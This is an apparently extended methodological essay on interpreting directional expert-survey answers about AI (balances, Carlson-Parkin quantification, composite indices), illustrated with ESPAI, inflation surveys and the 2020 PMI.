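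Fixing the reference point only partly solves the problem. If the surveyor kept asking whether spending should be higher than the first year's $100 million, experts who want double would soon all choose "much more", and the question would hit the ceiling described above. It is better to ask about the goal itself, for example what share of all AI research spending should go to safety, with ranges such as "under 1%", "1–3%", "3–10%" and "over 10%". The surveyor can keep the original question for continuity and publish the best available estimate of actual spending next to the answers.

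### Doubt disappears

Suppose each of 100 experts thinks a rise is 55% likely and a fall 45% likely. If the survey asks for one answer, all 100 will say "rise" because it is more likely. The balance is +100 and the disagreement is 0, even though every expert thinks the two outcomes are almost equally likely. If each expert then lowers the probability of a rise to 45%, the balance falls to -100. A much larger change of opinion, from 55% to 95%, would leave the balance at +100.

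In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1990), the economist Charles Manski worked out how much one can learn from answers of this kind. He considered yes-or-no surveys about whether people will do something, such as buy a car. He assumed the best possible case, in which people know their own chances and say "yes" when the chance is above half. Even then, a "yes" shows only that the probability is between 50% and 100%, and a "no" that it is between 0% and 50%.

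The same reasoning applies to experts who must choose between "rise" and "fall". If 70% say "rise", the average probability that all the experts give to a rise is at least 35%, which is half of 70%. It is at most 85%, because the other 30% could each give a rise a probability of up to 50%. In general, the limits are R/2 and (1 + R)/2, where R is the share who say "rise", so they are always 50 percentage points apart. Surveying more experts would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't narrow this gap.

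Most directional questions have three answers, which makes the responses even harder to interpret. In *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* (1999), Marcel Das, Jeff Dominitz and Arthur van Soest extended Manski's analysis to questions with more than two ordered answers and applied it to Dutch households' predictions of their own incomes. For such questions, the conclusions depend on how people choose an answer based on their beliefs. Some may choose the answer they consider most likely, while others may choose the one that contains the middle of the range they have in mind.

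Suppose an expert gives "rise" a probability of 40%, "no change" 35% and "fall" 25%. The most likely answer is "rise", but the median falls in "no change", because a rise and a fall are each less than 50% likely. An expert who goes by the average could answer "fall" if they expect any rise to be small and any fall to be large. If 100 experts all shared these beliefs, the balance would be +100, 0 or -100, depending only on which method they used. An instruction such as "choose the outcome you think most likely" removes this ambiguity and adds only one line to the survey.

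It still doesn't show how unsure the experts were. To measure that, the surveyor has to ask them for the probability of each direction. The average probability of a rise minus the average probability of a fall then gives a balance on the same scale from -100 to +100. In the opening example, this balance would be +10, and the news that reversed the ordinary balance would only move it to -10.

This version can hide disagreement. If 55 experts were certain of a rise and 45 were certain of a fall, the result would also be +10, so the surveyor should report how widely the individual probabilities vary. It also loses much of the simplicity of a directional question. A good compromise would be to ask everyone for a direction and also ask a random quarter of respondents for probabilities.

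### Stretching the scale

When a question has five answers, an analyst will want to say which of two groups is more optimistic on average. The five-option balance seems to make this possible, but it assumes that the step from "somewhat faster" to "much faster" is as large as the step from "current speed" to "somewhat faster". Respondents never agreed to that. Here are two imaginary groups, first with the usual weights and then with "much faster" counting three times as much:

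| | Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster | Usual weights | "Much faster" tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% | +15 | +15 |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% | +5 | +45 |

With the usual weights, group A favors speed more than group B does. If the people who chose "much faster" had something dramatic in mind, that answer should get a larger weight, and group B then favors speed more. Both sets of weights respect the order of the answers, and the answers can't show which set is right.

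Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made this objection to research on happiness, where surveys typically ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), they show that giving the answers better weights would not be enough, because two people who both answer "very happy" may still differ greatly in how happy they are. Real data almost never let a researcher be sure that one group is happier on average, whatever levels of happiness the answers stand for. That would require, among other things, that nobody in the happier group chose the lowest answer and nobody in the less happy group chose the highest.

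Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that the ranking of the two means can still be reversed unless the curves are equally wide. Suppose that happiness X has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Someone could just as well measure it as e^(cX), for any positive c. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the upper end of the scale, and the mean becomes e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). A wider curve now raises the mean, and the effect grows with c. If c is large enough, the group with the wider curve always has the higher mean. Stretching the lower end enough instead gives that group the lower mean. Bond and Lang could reverse the standard result in each of the nine well-known areas of happiness research they examined.

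Stretching the scale is a practical concern for AI because the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the measure. Two sensible analysts could therefore rank the same two groups of experts differently. The balance for the 2023 answers on pace also depends on how the options are weighted. It stays positive as long as "much slower" and "much faster" get equal and opposite weights and moderate answers count for no more than extreme ones. It is +10.8 if moderate answers count for nothing and +3.7 if they count in full. But some people who chose "much slower" may have wanted AI development to stop almost completely. If that answer counted three times as much, the five-option balance would be -2.4.

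The objection has limits. Spending has a natural unit, so a surveyor who wants to know which group expects more growth can ask for percentages. Feelings such as concern have no unit, so asking again can't solve the problem. The objection also doesn't apply to the plain three-answer balance, provided readers take it literally. In the table, 50% of group A want faster progress and 20% want slower, while group B divides 30% to 30%. Stretching the scale doesn't change those counts as long as "current speed" stays in the same place. Group A therefore has the higher net balance, +30 against 0, whatever "much faster" means, but its members don't necessarily want more speed on average than group B's.

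The same objection applies to comparisons over time, because the 2023 and 2024 respondents are also two groups. Numerical scales can have a similar problem, and they improve on ordered answers only if the numbers reflect what respondents think. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding or half the researchers, far more people than the team expected answered exactly 0% or exactly 100%, and the team suspects that some had misunderstood the question.

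### Why the balance is still worth calculating

Statistical offices have used balances for decades despite these objections, mainly because the alternatives have faults too and the balance's faults are easy to see. Anyone with the three shares can check a balance by subtracting one share from another. By contrast, ESPAI's forecast that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 comes from fitting a curve to each person's three estimates and averaging the curves, and a reader has to trust the people who did the fitting and averaging.

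Directional answers also need little cleaning. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 196 participants had given probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that something has happened within 20 years can't be lower than the chance that it has happened within 10. Others had entered a calendar year when the question asked for a number of years. Some wrote "never", which the team replaced with 100 million years. These decisions were reasonable, and the last one made no difference to the results, but a question with three answer options doesn't require them. A single extreme opinion also has little effect on the balance. Among 100 respondents, one who expects spending to grow a thousandfold would add about 1,000 percentage points to the average forecast but could change the balance by at most 2 points.

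The main attraction of business surveys is their speed, but AI surveys have mostly not achieved it so far. Portfolio.hu reports that ESPAI collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, 21 months later. AI moves so fast that the main findings were out of date by the time they were published. A balance takes a minute to compute, so results from a survey with ten directional questions and an automatic report could be ready to publish within a week.

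The last argument is that balances can be compared over time. If respondents have a constant habit, such as ticking "rise" only when they expect a change of at least 5%, its effect largely cancels out when a reader compares one balance with the next. This argument fails when there is a ceiling, a moving reference point or a large group of experts close to 50%, because the size of the error then depends on how far opinion has moved. It also fails when the mix of respondents changes.

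### What to publish with it

A surveyor can deal with most of these problems by printing a few more numbers. For the two ESPAI questions from 2023, a sufficient table would look like this:

| | Preferred pace of AI progress | Priority of AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower / much less | 5% | 2% |
| Somewhat slower / less | 30% | 6% |
| Current speed / about the same | 27% | 22% |
| Somewhat faster / more | 23% | 36% |
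| Much faster / much more | 16% | 34% |
| Answers to this question | 675 | 1,329 |
| Net balance, with 95% range | +4 (±6) | +62 (±3) |
| Disagreement (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The shares matter most because readers can use them to merge the answers differently, apply their own weights and calculate everything else in the table except the number of answers. That number has to be the number of people who answered the question, and a separate line should give the number who chose "don't know" or "other". The exact wording belongs above the table, since readers can't tell from "priority of AI safety research" alone that the question was about what society should do.

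Whole numbers are precise enough. The second decimal in a diffusion index of 51.85 represents less than one respondent out of 675, and the sampling uncertainty is more than 3 points in either direction. Rounding occasionally makes the shares add up to 99 or 101, as in the first column here, and a short note can explain that.

The balance is also the easiest figure in the table to leave out of a news story. An explanation of what +4 means takes about as long to read as the full breakdown: "Of 675 AI researchers, 38% would prefer faster progress, 35% slower and 27% the current speed."

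## Estimating the size of the expected change

A funder can't tell from a net balance of +50 on safety spending whether to plan for 3% more money or 30% more. Economists have had the same problem with inflation and output, and have devised several methods of converting the three shares into an average percentage change, a process they call quantification. Every method needs something from outside the shares, because "rise" and "fall" have no unit.

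### The Carlson-Parkin method

The economists John Carlson and Michael Parkin published the most widely used method in 1975. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each expert has a number in mind for the coming change.
- Across experts, these numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- All experts share a threshold d. They answer "rise" if their number is above d, "fall" if it is below -d, and "no change" otherwise.

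The fraction F who say "fall" is then the area under the curve to the left of -d, and the fraction R who say "rise" is the area to the right of d. The normal quantile function, Φ⁻¹, turns an area into a distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations:

a = Φ⁻¹(F) = (-d - μ) / σ

b = Φ⁻¹(1 - R) = (d - μ) / σ

Subtracting the first line from the second gives b - a = 2d/σ, and adding them gives a + b = -2μ/σ. The solution is:

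σ = 2d / (b - a)

μ = -d(a + b) / (b - a)

The table works this out for two groups with the same net balance.

| | 60% rise, 30% no change, 10% fall | 70% rise, 10% no change, 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Net balance | +50 | +50 |
| a | -1.28 | -0.84 |
| b | -0.25 | -0.52 |
| Mean expected change | 1.49d | 4.31d |
| Standard deviation | 1.95d | 6.30d |
| Mean if d is 5% | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Standard error of the mean, 100 respondents | 0.28d | 1.4d |

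The estimates differ by a factor of almost three because of the "no change" answers. Only 10% of the second group fall between -d and d, so their curve must be very wide compared with that band. A curve that wide must be centred far to the right for only 20% of it to lie below -d.

This makes the second estimate fragile. If two of the ten people who said "no change" switch, one to each side, the balance stays at +50 but the mean rises from 4.31d to 5.37d. The standard deviation measures how much the experts disagree, not how unsure each of them is.

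The same sensitivity appears in real answers to Pew's question about AI and jobs (19% more, 39% fewer, 42% neither). If all of the 42% meant "no change", the mean is -0.52d. If half of them had no opinion and the analyst leaves them out, the mean is -0.96d, nearly twice as large, while the balance only moves from -20 to -25. Because d is unknown, the expected loss could be 1% of jobs or 10%.

### Where the formula breaks down

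If nobody says "fall", a is minus infinity and the formula is undefined. Letting F shrink towards zero doesn't help, because the mean approaches d and the standard deviation approaches zero whether 20% or 90% of the experts say "rise". If nobody says "no change", a equals b and the formula divides by zero.

Expert surveys often have empty answer categories because they are small. Henzel and Wollmershäuser (2005), in *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method for the Quantification of Qualitative Inflation*, used the ifo Institute's World Economic Survey, which had about 1,100 experts in 90 countries. When a category was empty, they moved 1/(2n + 1) of all answers into it, where n is the number of respondents. This is less than half of one response, so the rounded counts stay the same.

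The correction is harmless in some cases but gives absurd results in others. If 75% say "rise", 25% say "fall" and nobody says "no change", the balance is again +50. The corrected estimate of the mean is then about 86d for 100 respondents and 172d for 200, so doubling the number of respondents doubles the estimate even though the shares are the same.

Müller (2010), in *You CAN Carlson-Parkin*, suggests assuming that half of the "no change" group expects a change below zero. Some evidence supports this: among firms that had expected no change, the median change that followed was zero. The share of all respondents below zero is then F, the share expecting a fall, plus half the "no change" share, which gives the analyst a usable quantile even when F is zero. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because when a quantity usually grows by half every year, people who tick "no change" probably expect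 a small rise.

### Finding the threshold

Carlson and Parkin estimated d by assuming that expectations are right on average. Suppose three past rounds gave means of 1.5d, 2d and 1.5d, and the quantity then grew by 10%, 20% and 20%. The expectations add up to 5d and the outcomes to 50%, so d must be 10%.

This method works only if the experts were right on average. Henzel and Wollmershäuser tried it on inflation forecasts from 1991 to 2004. For Germany, they got a plausible threshold, d, of 0.27 percentage points, but for France, Britain and the United States d was negative, which would mean that experts answer "higher" when they expect inflation to fall. In the early 1990s, American experts had kept predicting that inflation would rise while it was falling, so the method could make them right on average only by reversing their answers.

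Single rounds also affected the estimates greatly. In July 1996, all 16 Italian experts expected lower inflation. Dropping that round changed the Italian threshold from 0.65 to -8.19. In the French round from October 2000, 13 experts said "higher", one said "about the same" and seven said "lower". Dropping that round changed the French threshold from -0.61 to 1.94.

Some economists have let the threshold drift randomly from one period to the next. In *The Quantification of Qualitative Survey Data*, a critical review of the conversion methods, Nardo (2003) objected that neither economics nor psychology explains why people's thresholds would behave that way.

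Henzel and Wollmershäuser found a simpler solution, which was to ask. In July 2004, 437 experts stated the current inflation rate in their country, the rate above which they would tick "higher" and the rate below which they would tick "lower". The average thresholds grew with inflation:

| Current inflation | Ticks "higher" if expecting more than | Ticks "lower" if expecting less than |
|---|---|---|
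| 2% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 8.4% |

Psychologists have found this pattern in experiments with weights and sounds, where people need a bigger change to notice a difference when the starting weight is heavier or the starting sound is louder. The difference between the upper and lower thresholds was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Asking directly also avoids assuming that experts are right on average, so the researchers could test whether they were. American experts had overestimated inflation by 0.43 percentage points on average, an error that the original method would have hidden. But even professional economists found the question awkward. Thirty-five people put both thresholds on the same side of the current rate, and 37 wrote the same number three times. After removing incomplete and contradictory answers, and six from a country with extreme inflation, the researchers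 had 285 answers left.

### Two methods without a bell curve

The regression approach, which Anderson began in 1952 and the econometrician Hashem Pesaran extended in 1984, estimates the average change as:

average change = αR - βF

Here α is the average rise among those who say "rise", and β the average fall among those who say "fall". The analyst finds both by comparing past official figures with the shares of firms that reported a rise or a fall over the same period, and applies them to firms' answers about the future. If α and β are equal, the result is the net balance times a constant.

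This method doesn't assume a bell curve or a shared threshold, and it still works when a category is empty. It does assume that "rise" stands for the same average amount in a boom as in a slump, although Pesaran also developed versions that relax this assumption. It also assumes that people use "rise" in the same way about the future as about the past. Surveys of French and German firms cast some doubt on this, because more firms expect "no change" than later report it. This gap is natural, since firms can't anticipate shocks, but it means that an expected rise and an actual one may differ in typical size.

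Survey answers are noisy as well, and the noise pulls the estimates of α and β towards zero. Some economists therefore reverse the regression, using the official figures to explain the shares, and then work out which figure would best fit the latest answers.

The conditional-expectations method calculates the average expected change by multiplying each group's expected change by its share of respondents and adding the results. If there are no past survey rounds, an analyst can estimate each group's expected change from the quantity's history, for example by assigning the average past rise to everyone who says "rise". This avoids the need for a long survey record, but it assumes that people who expect a rise expect a typical one. If everyone on a panel expected an unprecedented surge, the panel's estimated forecast would still be the average past rise.

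The next table applies all three methods to the two groups with a balance of +50. The inputs are invented: d is 5%, α is 12%, β is 6%, past rises averaged 15%, and past falls averaged 5%.

| Method | 60% / 30% / 10% | 70% / 10% / 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson-Parkin | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Regression | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Conditional expectations | 8.5% | 9.5% |

Carlson-Parkin is the only one of the three methods that treats a shortage of "no change" answers as a sign of large expected changes. This adds valuable information that the other methods leave out if the experts' numbers are normally distributed, but it is the method's most dangerous feature if they are not. Results are easy to compare with *quantification* (Zuckarelli, 2016), a free package for the statistical language R that covers all three methods and the plain balance.

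### How well the conversions work for firms and consumers

Converting directional answers into numerical estimates is not always worthwhile. Driver and Urga (2004), in *Transforming Qualitative Survey Data*, compared conversion methods on six variables from the industrial trends survey of the Confederation of British Industry (CBI). They found the plain balance satisfactory for investment, output and exports, but did not reach the same conclusion for employment, prices and costs.

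A stricter test compares a person's verbal answer with the same person's number. Müller (2009), in *The information content of qualitative survey data*, did this firm by firm and found that respondents gave correct information "by and large", which supports the Carlson-Parkin method. Two other studies that paired verbal and numerical answers reached opposite conclusions about it:

- Maag (2009), in *On the accuracy of the probability method for quantifying beliefs about inflation*, used a Swedish consumer survey. The method's assumptions failed, and people's answers didn't even line up in order with their numbers. Yet the converted series was highly correlated with the true average. It was less good at measuring disagreement, for which a simple index of how the answers were spread did better.
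- Breitung and Schmeling (2011), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, used stock market forecasts and found a surprisingly weak correlation. They blame thresholds that differ for rises and falls and change over time. Differences between individual forecasters mattered little.

Maag's result from the Swedish data supports using converted figures to see when expectations rise and fall, but gives less support for using them to estimate the size of the expected change. A series that is always half the true average is still perfectly correlated with it, so a funder who needs to know whether experts expect 3% or 30% can't rely on the correlation alone.

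British data show that a real signal in survey answers can be of little practical use. *Qualitative Business Surveys* (Lui, Mitchell and Weale, 2010) matched 807 firms' answers to the CBI about recent output with the turnover figures the same firms sent to the statistics office between 2000 and 2004. The table shows average turnover growth in single months, grouped by the firms' CBI answers.

| Month | Firms that said "up" | "Same" | "Down" |
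|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the survey month | +3.1% | +0.2% | -1.7% |
| The survey month | -0.1% | +0.7% | +0.5% |

The answers clearly reflected what had happened two months earlier but not what was happening at the time. The researchers predicted each firm's latest growth from its past turnover, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.564 with the actual figures. Adding the survey answers raised the correlation to 0.565. They point out that these were calm years, in which forecasts from past figures do well, so the survey might have helped more in a crisis.

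*The utility of expectational data* (2011), by the same three researchers, examines answers about the future rather than the past. It reports that firms' expectations were rational forecasts of their later directional answers, but not of their actual figures. A directional survey can therefore pass a test against later directional answers and still be a poor guide to amounts.

### Why AI makes the threshold harder to find

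Estimating d from past outcomes requires many rounds of the same directional question and a record of the outcome for each. ESPAI has had only four rounds. One round was enough to move Italy's threshold from 0.65 to -8.19 in a survey with about 50 rounds, so a threshold based on four would be very unreliable.

For capabilities, the record of outcomes is also unreliable. Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 60% to 90% to 98%. The measured gain falls from 30 points to 8 because few unsolved questions remain, while experts may reasonably keep saying "rise". Matching their answers to the shrinking gains would make d too small, and the error would carry over to the next benchmark.

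The assumption that experts are right on average is especially risky in a field where progress keeps surprising forecasters. If experts always expect half the growth that occurs, the method doubles d and makes their forecasts look accurate, so nobody could use the converted figures to test how good the forecasts were.

Skewed expectations also make the average hard to estimate. Suppose that out of 100 experts, 60 expect spending to grow by 20%, 30 expect no change and 10 expect a fall of 10%. The average is 11%. If ten of the 60 come to expect growth of 300% instead, the average rises to 39%, but everyone ticks the same box as before, so no method based on the shares alone can detect the difference. Using the logarithm of growth allows for a long upper tail, but the analyst still has to guess its length.

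### Asking some of the experts for numbers

The easiest improvement is to state the no-change band in the question. If the band is 5% and respondents keep to it, d is 5% and doesn't need to be estimated. To check whether they keep to it and how large the changes they expect are, the surveyor can also ask a random quarter of them for a percentage. The question about direction should come first, because people who have just written "4%" may work out the direction from that number instead of giving their impression.

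Suppose 300 experts give a direction and 75 of them also give a number:

| Answer | Share of all 300 | Average number in the subsample |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 60% | +25% |
| No change | 30% | +2% |
| Fall | 10% | -8% |

The paired answers reveal the thresholds. If the highest number from anyone who said "no change" is 7% and the lowest from anyone who said "rise" is 10%, the upper threshold u is about 8.5%. If the corresponding numbers on the other side are -2% and -5%, the lower threshold is about -3.5%, so its size l is 3.5%. In practice the groups will overlap, and the analyst can choose the cut-off that puts the fewest people on the wrong side. With unequal thresholds, the Carlson-Parkin mean becomes:

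μ = (ua + lb) / (a - b)

For these shares, that gives 11.5%.

The subsample also allows a calculation that doesn't need a threshold or a bell curve. Multiplying each group's average number by its share and adding the results gives 0.6 × 25 + 0.3 × 2 - 0.1 × 8, or 14.8%. This is the conditional-expectations method with current numbers instead of historical ones, and it is better here because it accounts for the few experts who expect enormous growth. Only seven or eight people in the subsample would have said "fall", so their average is imprecise, but it has a weight of just 10%.

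If the 75 numbers are available anyway, the other 225 answers only make the estimate somewhat more precise. The directional question saves more effort when the survey is repeated often. A surveyor could ask for directions every three months and for numbers once a year, using the latest group averages in between. The yearly update is needed because the inflation experts' thresholds widened as inflation rose. AI experts who are used to rapid growth may also need to expect a larger change before they tick "rise".

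Experts who are reluctant to name one figure can give probabilities instead, such as the chance that spending will grow by more than 5%, 20% or 50%.

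## Combining several questions into a composite index

A survey that covers capabilities, risk and safety investment produces at least three balances, and its organisers will be tempted to merge them into one number, as economists routinely do. For example, the purchasing managers' index combines five questions and the ifo Business Climate Index combines two.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a detailed guide to the work. It deals mainly with indices that rank countries, but most of its ten steps carry over to surveys. The organisers of an AI index would have to:

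- state what the index measures
- choose questions that measure it
- decide for each question whether "rise" pushes the index up or down
- put the balances on one scale
- give each balance a weight
- combine them
- test how much the result depends on these choices

The handbook's ten steps do not include deciding the direction, or sign, of each question, although for an index about AI this can matter more than any of them. The issue hardly arises in the handbook's main example, an index of countries' technological achievement, because more patents, internet access and schooling all count as better.

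### The signs decide the headline

In an invented survey, the net balance is +80 for capabilities, +40 for risk and +30 for safety investment. Three reasonable people could combine these balances in three ways:

| What the index is meant to measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How widely experts expect increases of any kind | (80 + 40 + 30) / 3 | +50 |
| How good the outlook is, if more capable AI is welcome | (80 - 40 + 30) / 3 | +23.3 |
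| How good the outlook is, if more capable AI is a danger in itself | (-80 - 40 + 30) / 3 | -30 |

A newspaper could report a boom, mild optimism or alarm from the same expert answers, depending on a decision the organisers made before the survey. Whether capabilities get a positive or negative sign in the index is also a value judgement on which experts disagree. In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of respondents preferred faster progress and 35% preferred slower.

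The University of Michigan's consumer survey assigns a sign to individual answers. According to its *Index Calculations*, each of the five questions contributes the percentage of favourable replies minus the percentage of unfavourable ones. These labels suit a consumer survey because hardly anyone would dispute that being better off is favourable. Anyone using the same labels in an AI survey would have to explain why "capabilities will rise" is a favourable reply.

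Organisers can avoid some of these arguments by defining the index narrowly. The OECD handbook criticises many indices for mixing inputs with outputs. An innovation index, for example, might add research spending to the number of new products, although only the products measure how well a country innovates. Safety investment is likewise an input, meant to produce lower risk, so an index of how dangerous experts expect AI to become needs only questions about risk.

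### When late deliveries counted as good news

A sign can also be right for decades and then fail, as happened to the purchasing managers' index (PMI) in 2020. The index combines five diffusion indices. IHS Markit, a data company that later merged into S&P Global, describes the weights used in its own PMIs, which Theodore Torda of the US Department of Commerce originally worked out:

| Component | Weight | Pushes the PMI up when |
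|---|---|---|
| New orders | 30% | Orders rise |
| Output | 25% | Output rises |
| Employment | 20% | Employment rises |
| Suppliers' delivery times | 15% | Deliveries take longer |
| Stocks of purchases | 10% | Stocks rise |

Chris Williamson, an economist at S&P Global, explained in May 2020 why the PMI counts slow deliveries as a good sign. When factories get more orders, they buy more parts, and suppliers who run short of stock deliver late. In a slump, suppliers have unsold parts and deliver quickly. The rule worked in 2008 and 2009, when fast deliveries pulled the PMI down during the financial crisis, and in 2018, when strong demand caused delays.

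In early 2020, deliveries slowed because the pandemic had closed the suppliers' factories. The Institute for Supply Management (ISM), which publishes the best-known American PMI, gives the five components equal weight. The first six rows of this table come from ISM (2020), and the others recalculate the index from the same components:

| | March 2020 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New orders | 42.2 | 27.1 |
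| Production | 47.7 | 27.5 |
| Employment | 43.8 | 27.5 |
| Inventories | 46.9 | 49.7 |
| Supplier deliveries (above 50 means slower) | 65.0 | 76.0 |
| **Published PMI** | **49.1** | **41.5** |
| PMI with Torda's weights | 47.8 | 36.9 |
| PMI without deliveries | 45.2 | 33.0 |
| PMI with slow deliveries counted as bad | 43.1 | 31.2 |

The published index fell by 7.6 points. Without deliveries, it would have fallen by 12.2. Economists polled by Reuters had expected a reading of 36.9. In the press reactions collected in ISM's *ROB Roundup* (2020), CNBC's headline said the index had beaten expectations, while Bloomberg noted that longer delivery times had held it up. The PMI was above its low point in the financial crisis, although the production index was at its lowest since records began in 1948. ISM warned that the economy had probably contracted more sharply than the PMI indicated.

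The global PMI for April 2020 had the same problem. IHS Markit found that delivery times were the only one of its five components to raise the index.

In 2021 demand recovered but supplies did not, and the same sign misled people in another way. Analysts often charted the manufacturing PMI alongside the services index, which comes from a single question about activity. According to S&P Global, these charts made manufacturing seem to be growing faster than services, when for much of the year its output was growing more slowly. Delivery delays had inflated only the manufacturing index. Williamson advised analysts interested in production to use the answers to the production question.

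The sign for deliveries was based on a theory about why deliveries slow down, and it failed when the cause changed. Safety investment has the same weakness, because an index with a fixed sign counts any rise as an improvement. A rise is good news if governments are spending more because they have become more careful, but it is at best a response to bad news if they are spending more because AI systems have started causing serious accidents.

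### One scale, but unequal influence

Balances calculated with the same formula share a scale from -100 to +100, but published indices often convert the result to another scale. The University of Michigan calculates its index by adding 100 to each of five balances, summing them, dividing by 6.7558 so that the result can be compared with 1966, and adding 2. If favourable and unfavourable replies are equally common on every question, the index is therefore 76. A reading of 80 corresponds to an average balance of about +5, although it may look gloomy to someone who takes 100 as normal. An AI index that stays on the original scale avoids this confusion because zero still means that rises and falls cancel out.

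A shared scale doesn't give the questions equal influence, because some balances move much more than others. If the balances move independently, the variance of the index from one round to the next is:

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + w₃²σ₃²

Here w is the weight of a balance and σ is its standard deviation over past rounds. Suppose each balance has a weight of one third, and the standard deviations are 2 points for capabilities, 20 for risk and 5 for safety investment. The squares are 4, 400 and 25, so risk accounts for 93% of the variance and capabilities for less than 1%. The index would mostly track risk, falling when the risk balance rose, though readers would believe they were following all three subjects.

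The usual remedy is to standardise each balance by subtracting its past average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every question the same spread. But calculating the past average and standard deviation requires a long series, which no AI survey has. Standardising can also amplify noise. If 675 people answer the question about capabilities, chance alone makes a balance of +80 vary by about 2 points, so all the movement in this example could be sampling error. Standardising would give that error as much influence on the index as real changes in opinion about risk.

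### What a weight means

The weights in an average determine how much a change in one question offsets a change in another. With equal weights, a 10-point rise in the balance for safety investment exactly offsets a 10-point rise in the balance for risk. Most people who choose equal weights mean only that the questions are equally important, which the OECD handbook warns is a different claim. Exact offsetting is especially hard to defend for balances because they don't measure the size of the changes experts expect. The 10 more experts in every 100 who expect safety investment to rise may expect a slight increase, while the 10 more who expect risk to rise may expect a far larger one.

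Torda could choose the PMI's weights by a practical test, because the aim was to anticipate changes in gross domestic product (GDP). New orders got the most weight because they tend to move first. S&P Global later found that this reasoning still largely held in the euro area. New orders matched official manufacturing growth best with a one-month lead, output matched it best with no lead or lag, and the other three components lagged.

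AI has no equivalent of GDP, so nobody can choose the weights by testing how well the index anticipates it. Experts could instead divide 100 points among the questions according to importance. According to the OECD handbook, this is suitable for up to 10 or 12 items, beyond which the task becomes too taxing. The weights would then have a known origin, but they would measure opinions about importance, and the average would still use them to set how much a rise on one question offsets a fall on another. Equal weights are the simplest choice when nobody has a good argument for others, but they need the same explanation as any other weights.

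### Cancellation

Suppose that a year later the invented survey finds this:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | +80 | +80 |
| Risk | +40 | +70 |
| Safety investment | +30 | +60 |
| Index with risk counted as bad | +23.3 | +23.3 |

Many more experts now expect AI to become more dangerous, and many more expect spending on safety to grow. Both changes would be important news in this field, yet the index hasn't moved. The version that also counts capabilities as bad is unchanged too, at -30. Only the plain average changes, rising from +50 to +70. It would have risen by the same amount if risk had gone up by 60 points instead of 30 and expectations about spending hadn't changed.

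A different kind of average reduces the problem a little. The ifo Business Climate Index combines a balance for firms' current situation with one for their expectations over the next six months. Wohlrabe, in *The ifo Business Climate Index for Germany*, gives the formula, a geometric mean:

climate = √[(situation + 200) × (expectations + 200)] - 200

Adding 200 to each balance keeps both terms positive, so the square root exists. *ifo Business Climate Index for Germany* describes a month in which 35% of firms call their situation good and 25% call it poor, a balance of +10. If the balance for expectations were -20, the climate would be -5.6, compared with -5 for an ordinary average. The gap is wider when the two balances are far apart. With balances of +100 and -100, the climate would be -26.8, compared with an ordinary average of 0. Wohlrabe notes that the two methods differ little at the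 main levels of the German survey and rarely disagree about turning points.

For three balances, the equivalent is the cube root of the product. With risk counted as bad, the AI index would fall from +17.6 in the first round to +11.5 in the second, reflecting the wider gap between the balances. But the size of the fall depends on the number 200. Adding 110 instead would also keep every term positive, and the index would then fall from +13.0 to -1.1. The arbitrary constant matters less for the ifo Institute because its two balances usually stay fairly close together. The AI balances don't, so the choice of constant would partly determine the reported change.

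Even a geometric mean lets a good result make up for a bad one. The OECD handbook recommends methods that prevent this where it is unacceptable. For a survey, the simplest is to report the worst balance after setting the signs. In the example, this index would fall from -40 to -70. This method draws attention to risk but leaves out the other balances.

### Questions that overlap or affect one another

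Adding a question can change the index without adding information. Suppose the organisers of the invented survey also ask whether AI-assisted cyberattacks will become more harmful, and the balance is again +40, largely because the experts have the same dangers in mind as in the first risk question. The index falls from +23.3 to +7.5 because two of the four questions are now about risk. Averaging the two risk questions first, and then averaging the three subjects, brings it back to +23.3.

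Two questions can be highly correlated and still measure different things. The OECD handbook discusses an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, in which the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two were nearly duplicates statistically, but getting online and building a website are different achievements, and someone could reasonably count both. After one round, the organisers of an AI survey can calculate such correlations from individual experts' answers, but they still have to decide whether the questions measure the same thing.

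The index is harder to interpret when the trends it combines affect one another. More capable systems may create more risk, and more risk may lead governments to spend more on safety. If one dangerous new system raises all three balances by 10 points, the index with risk counted as bad rises by 3.3 points, so the system's arrival looks like an improvement.

Experts' risk forecasts may also already account for safety spending. Someone who expects large new safety budgets to prevent accidents will forecast a lower risk, so an index that combines forecasts of risk and spending counts the same budgets twice. Asking about risk "if safety spending stays at its current level" would avoid this, but the answers would no longer be unconditional forecasts.

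Some experts will also answer only some of the questions. If 400 people give a view on capabilities and only 100 of them feel able to judge safety budgets, the index mixes the opinions of two groups. Using only the 100 who answered everything means the same people answer every question, but people who know about safety budgets may view capabilities differently from the other 300.

### When a question is replaced

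Every composite that lasts long enough has to change its questions. Suppose the question about the level of capabilities, which has a balance of +80, is replaced by a better one about whether progress will speed up, which has a balance of +20. The index drops from +23.3 to +3.3 although nobody has changed their mind.

As with a changed threshold, the organisers can join the two series by asking both questions in one round. In this case, they would add the 20-point gap to the new index. Similarly, the Michigan index formula permanently adds 2 points to correct for changes to the sample design in the 1950s. But a constant works only if the gap stays the same, and there is little reason to expect that when the two questions are about different things.

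When the components of an index change, it is better to recalculate its past values if the data exist. Until April 2018, ifo's headline index left out services, which now have a weight of 50.5%, compared with 30.2% for manufacturing. Wohlrabe shows the new index back to 2005, the first year for which ifo publishes results for services. Studying earlier years requires a series that covers a different part of the economy.

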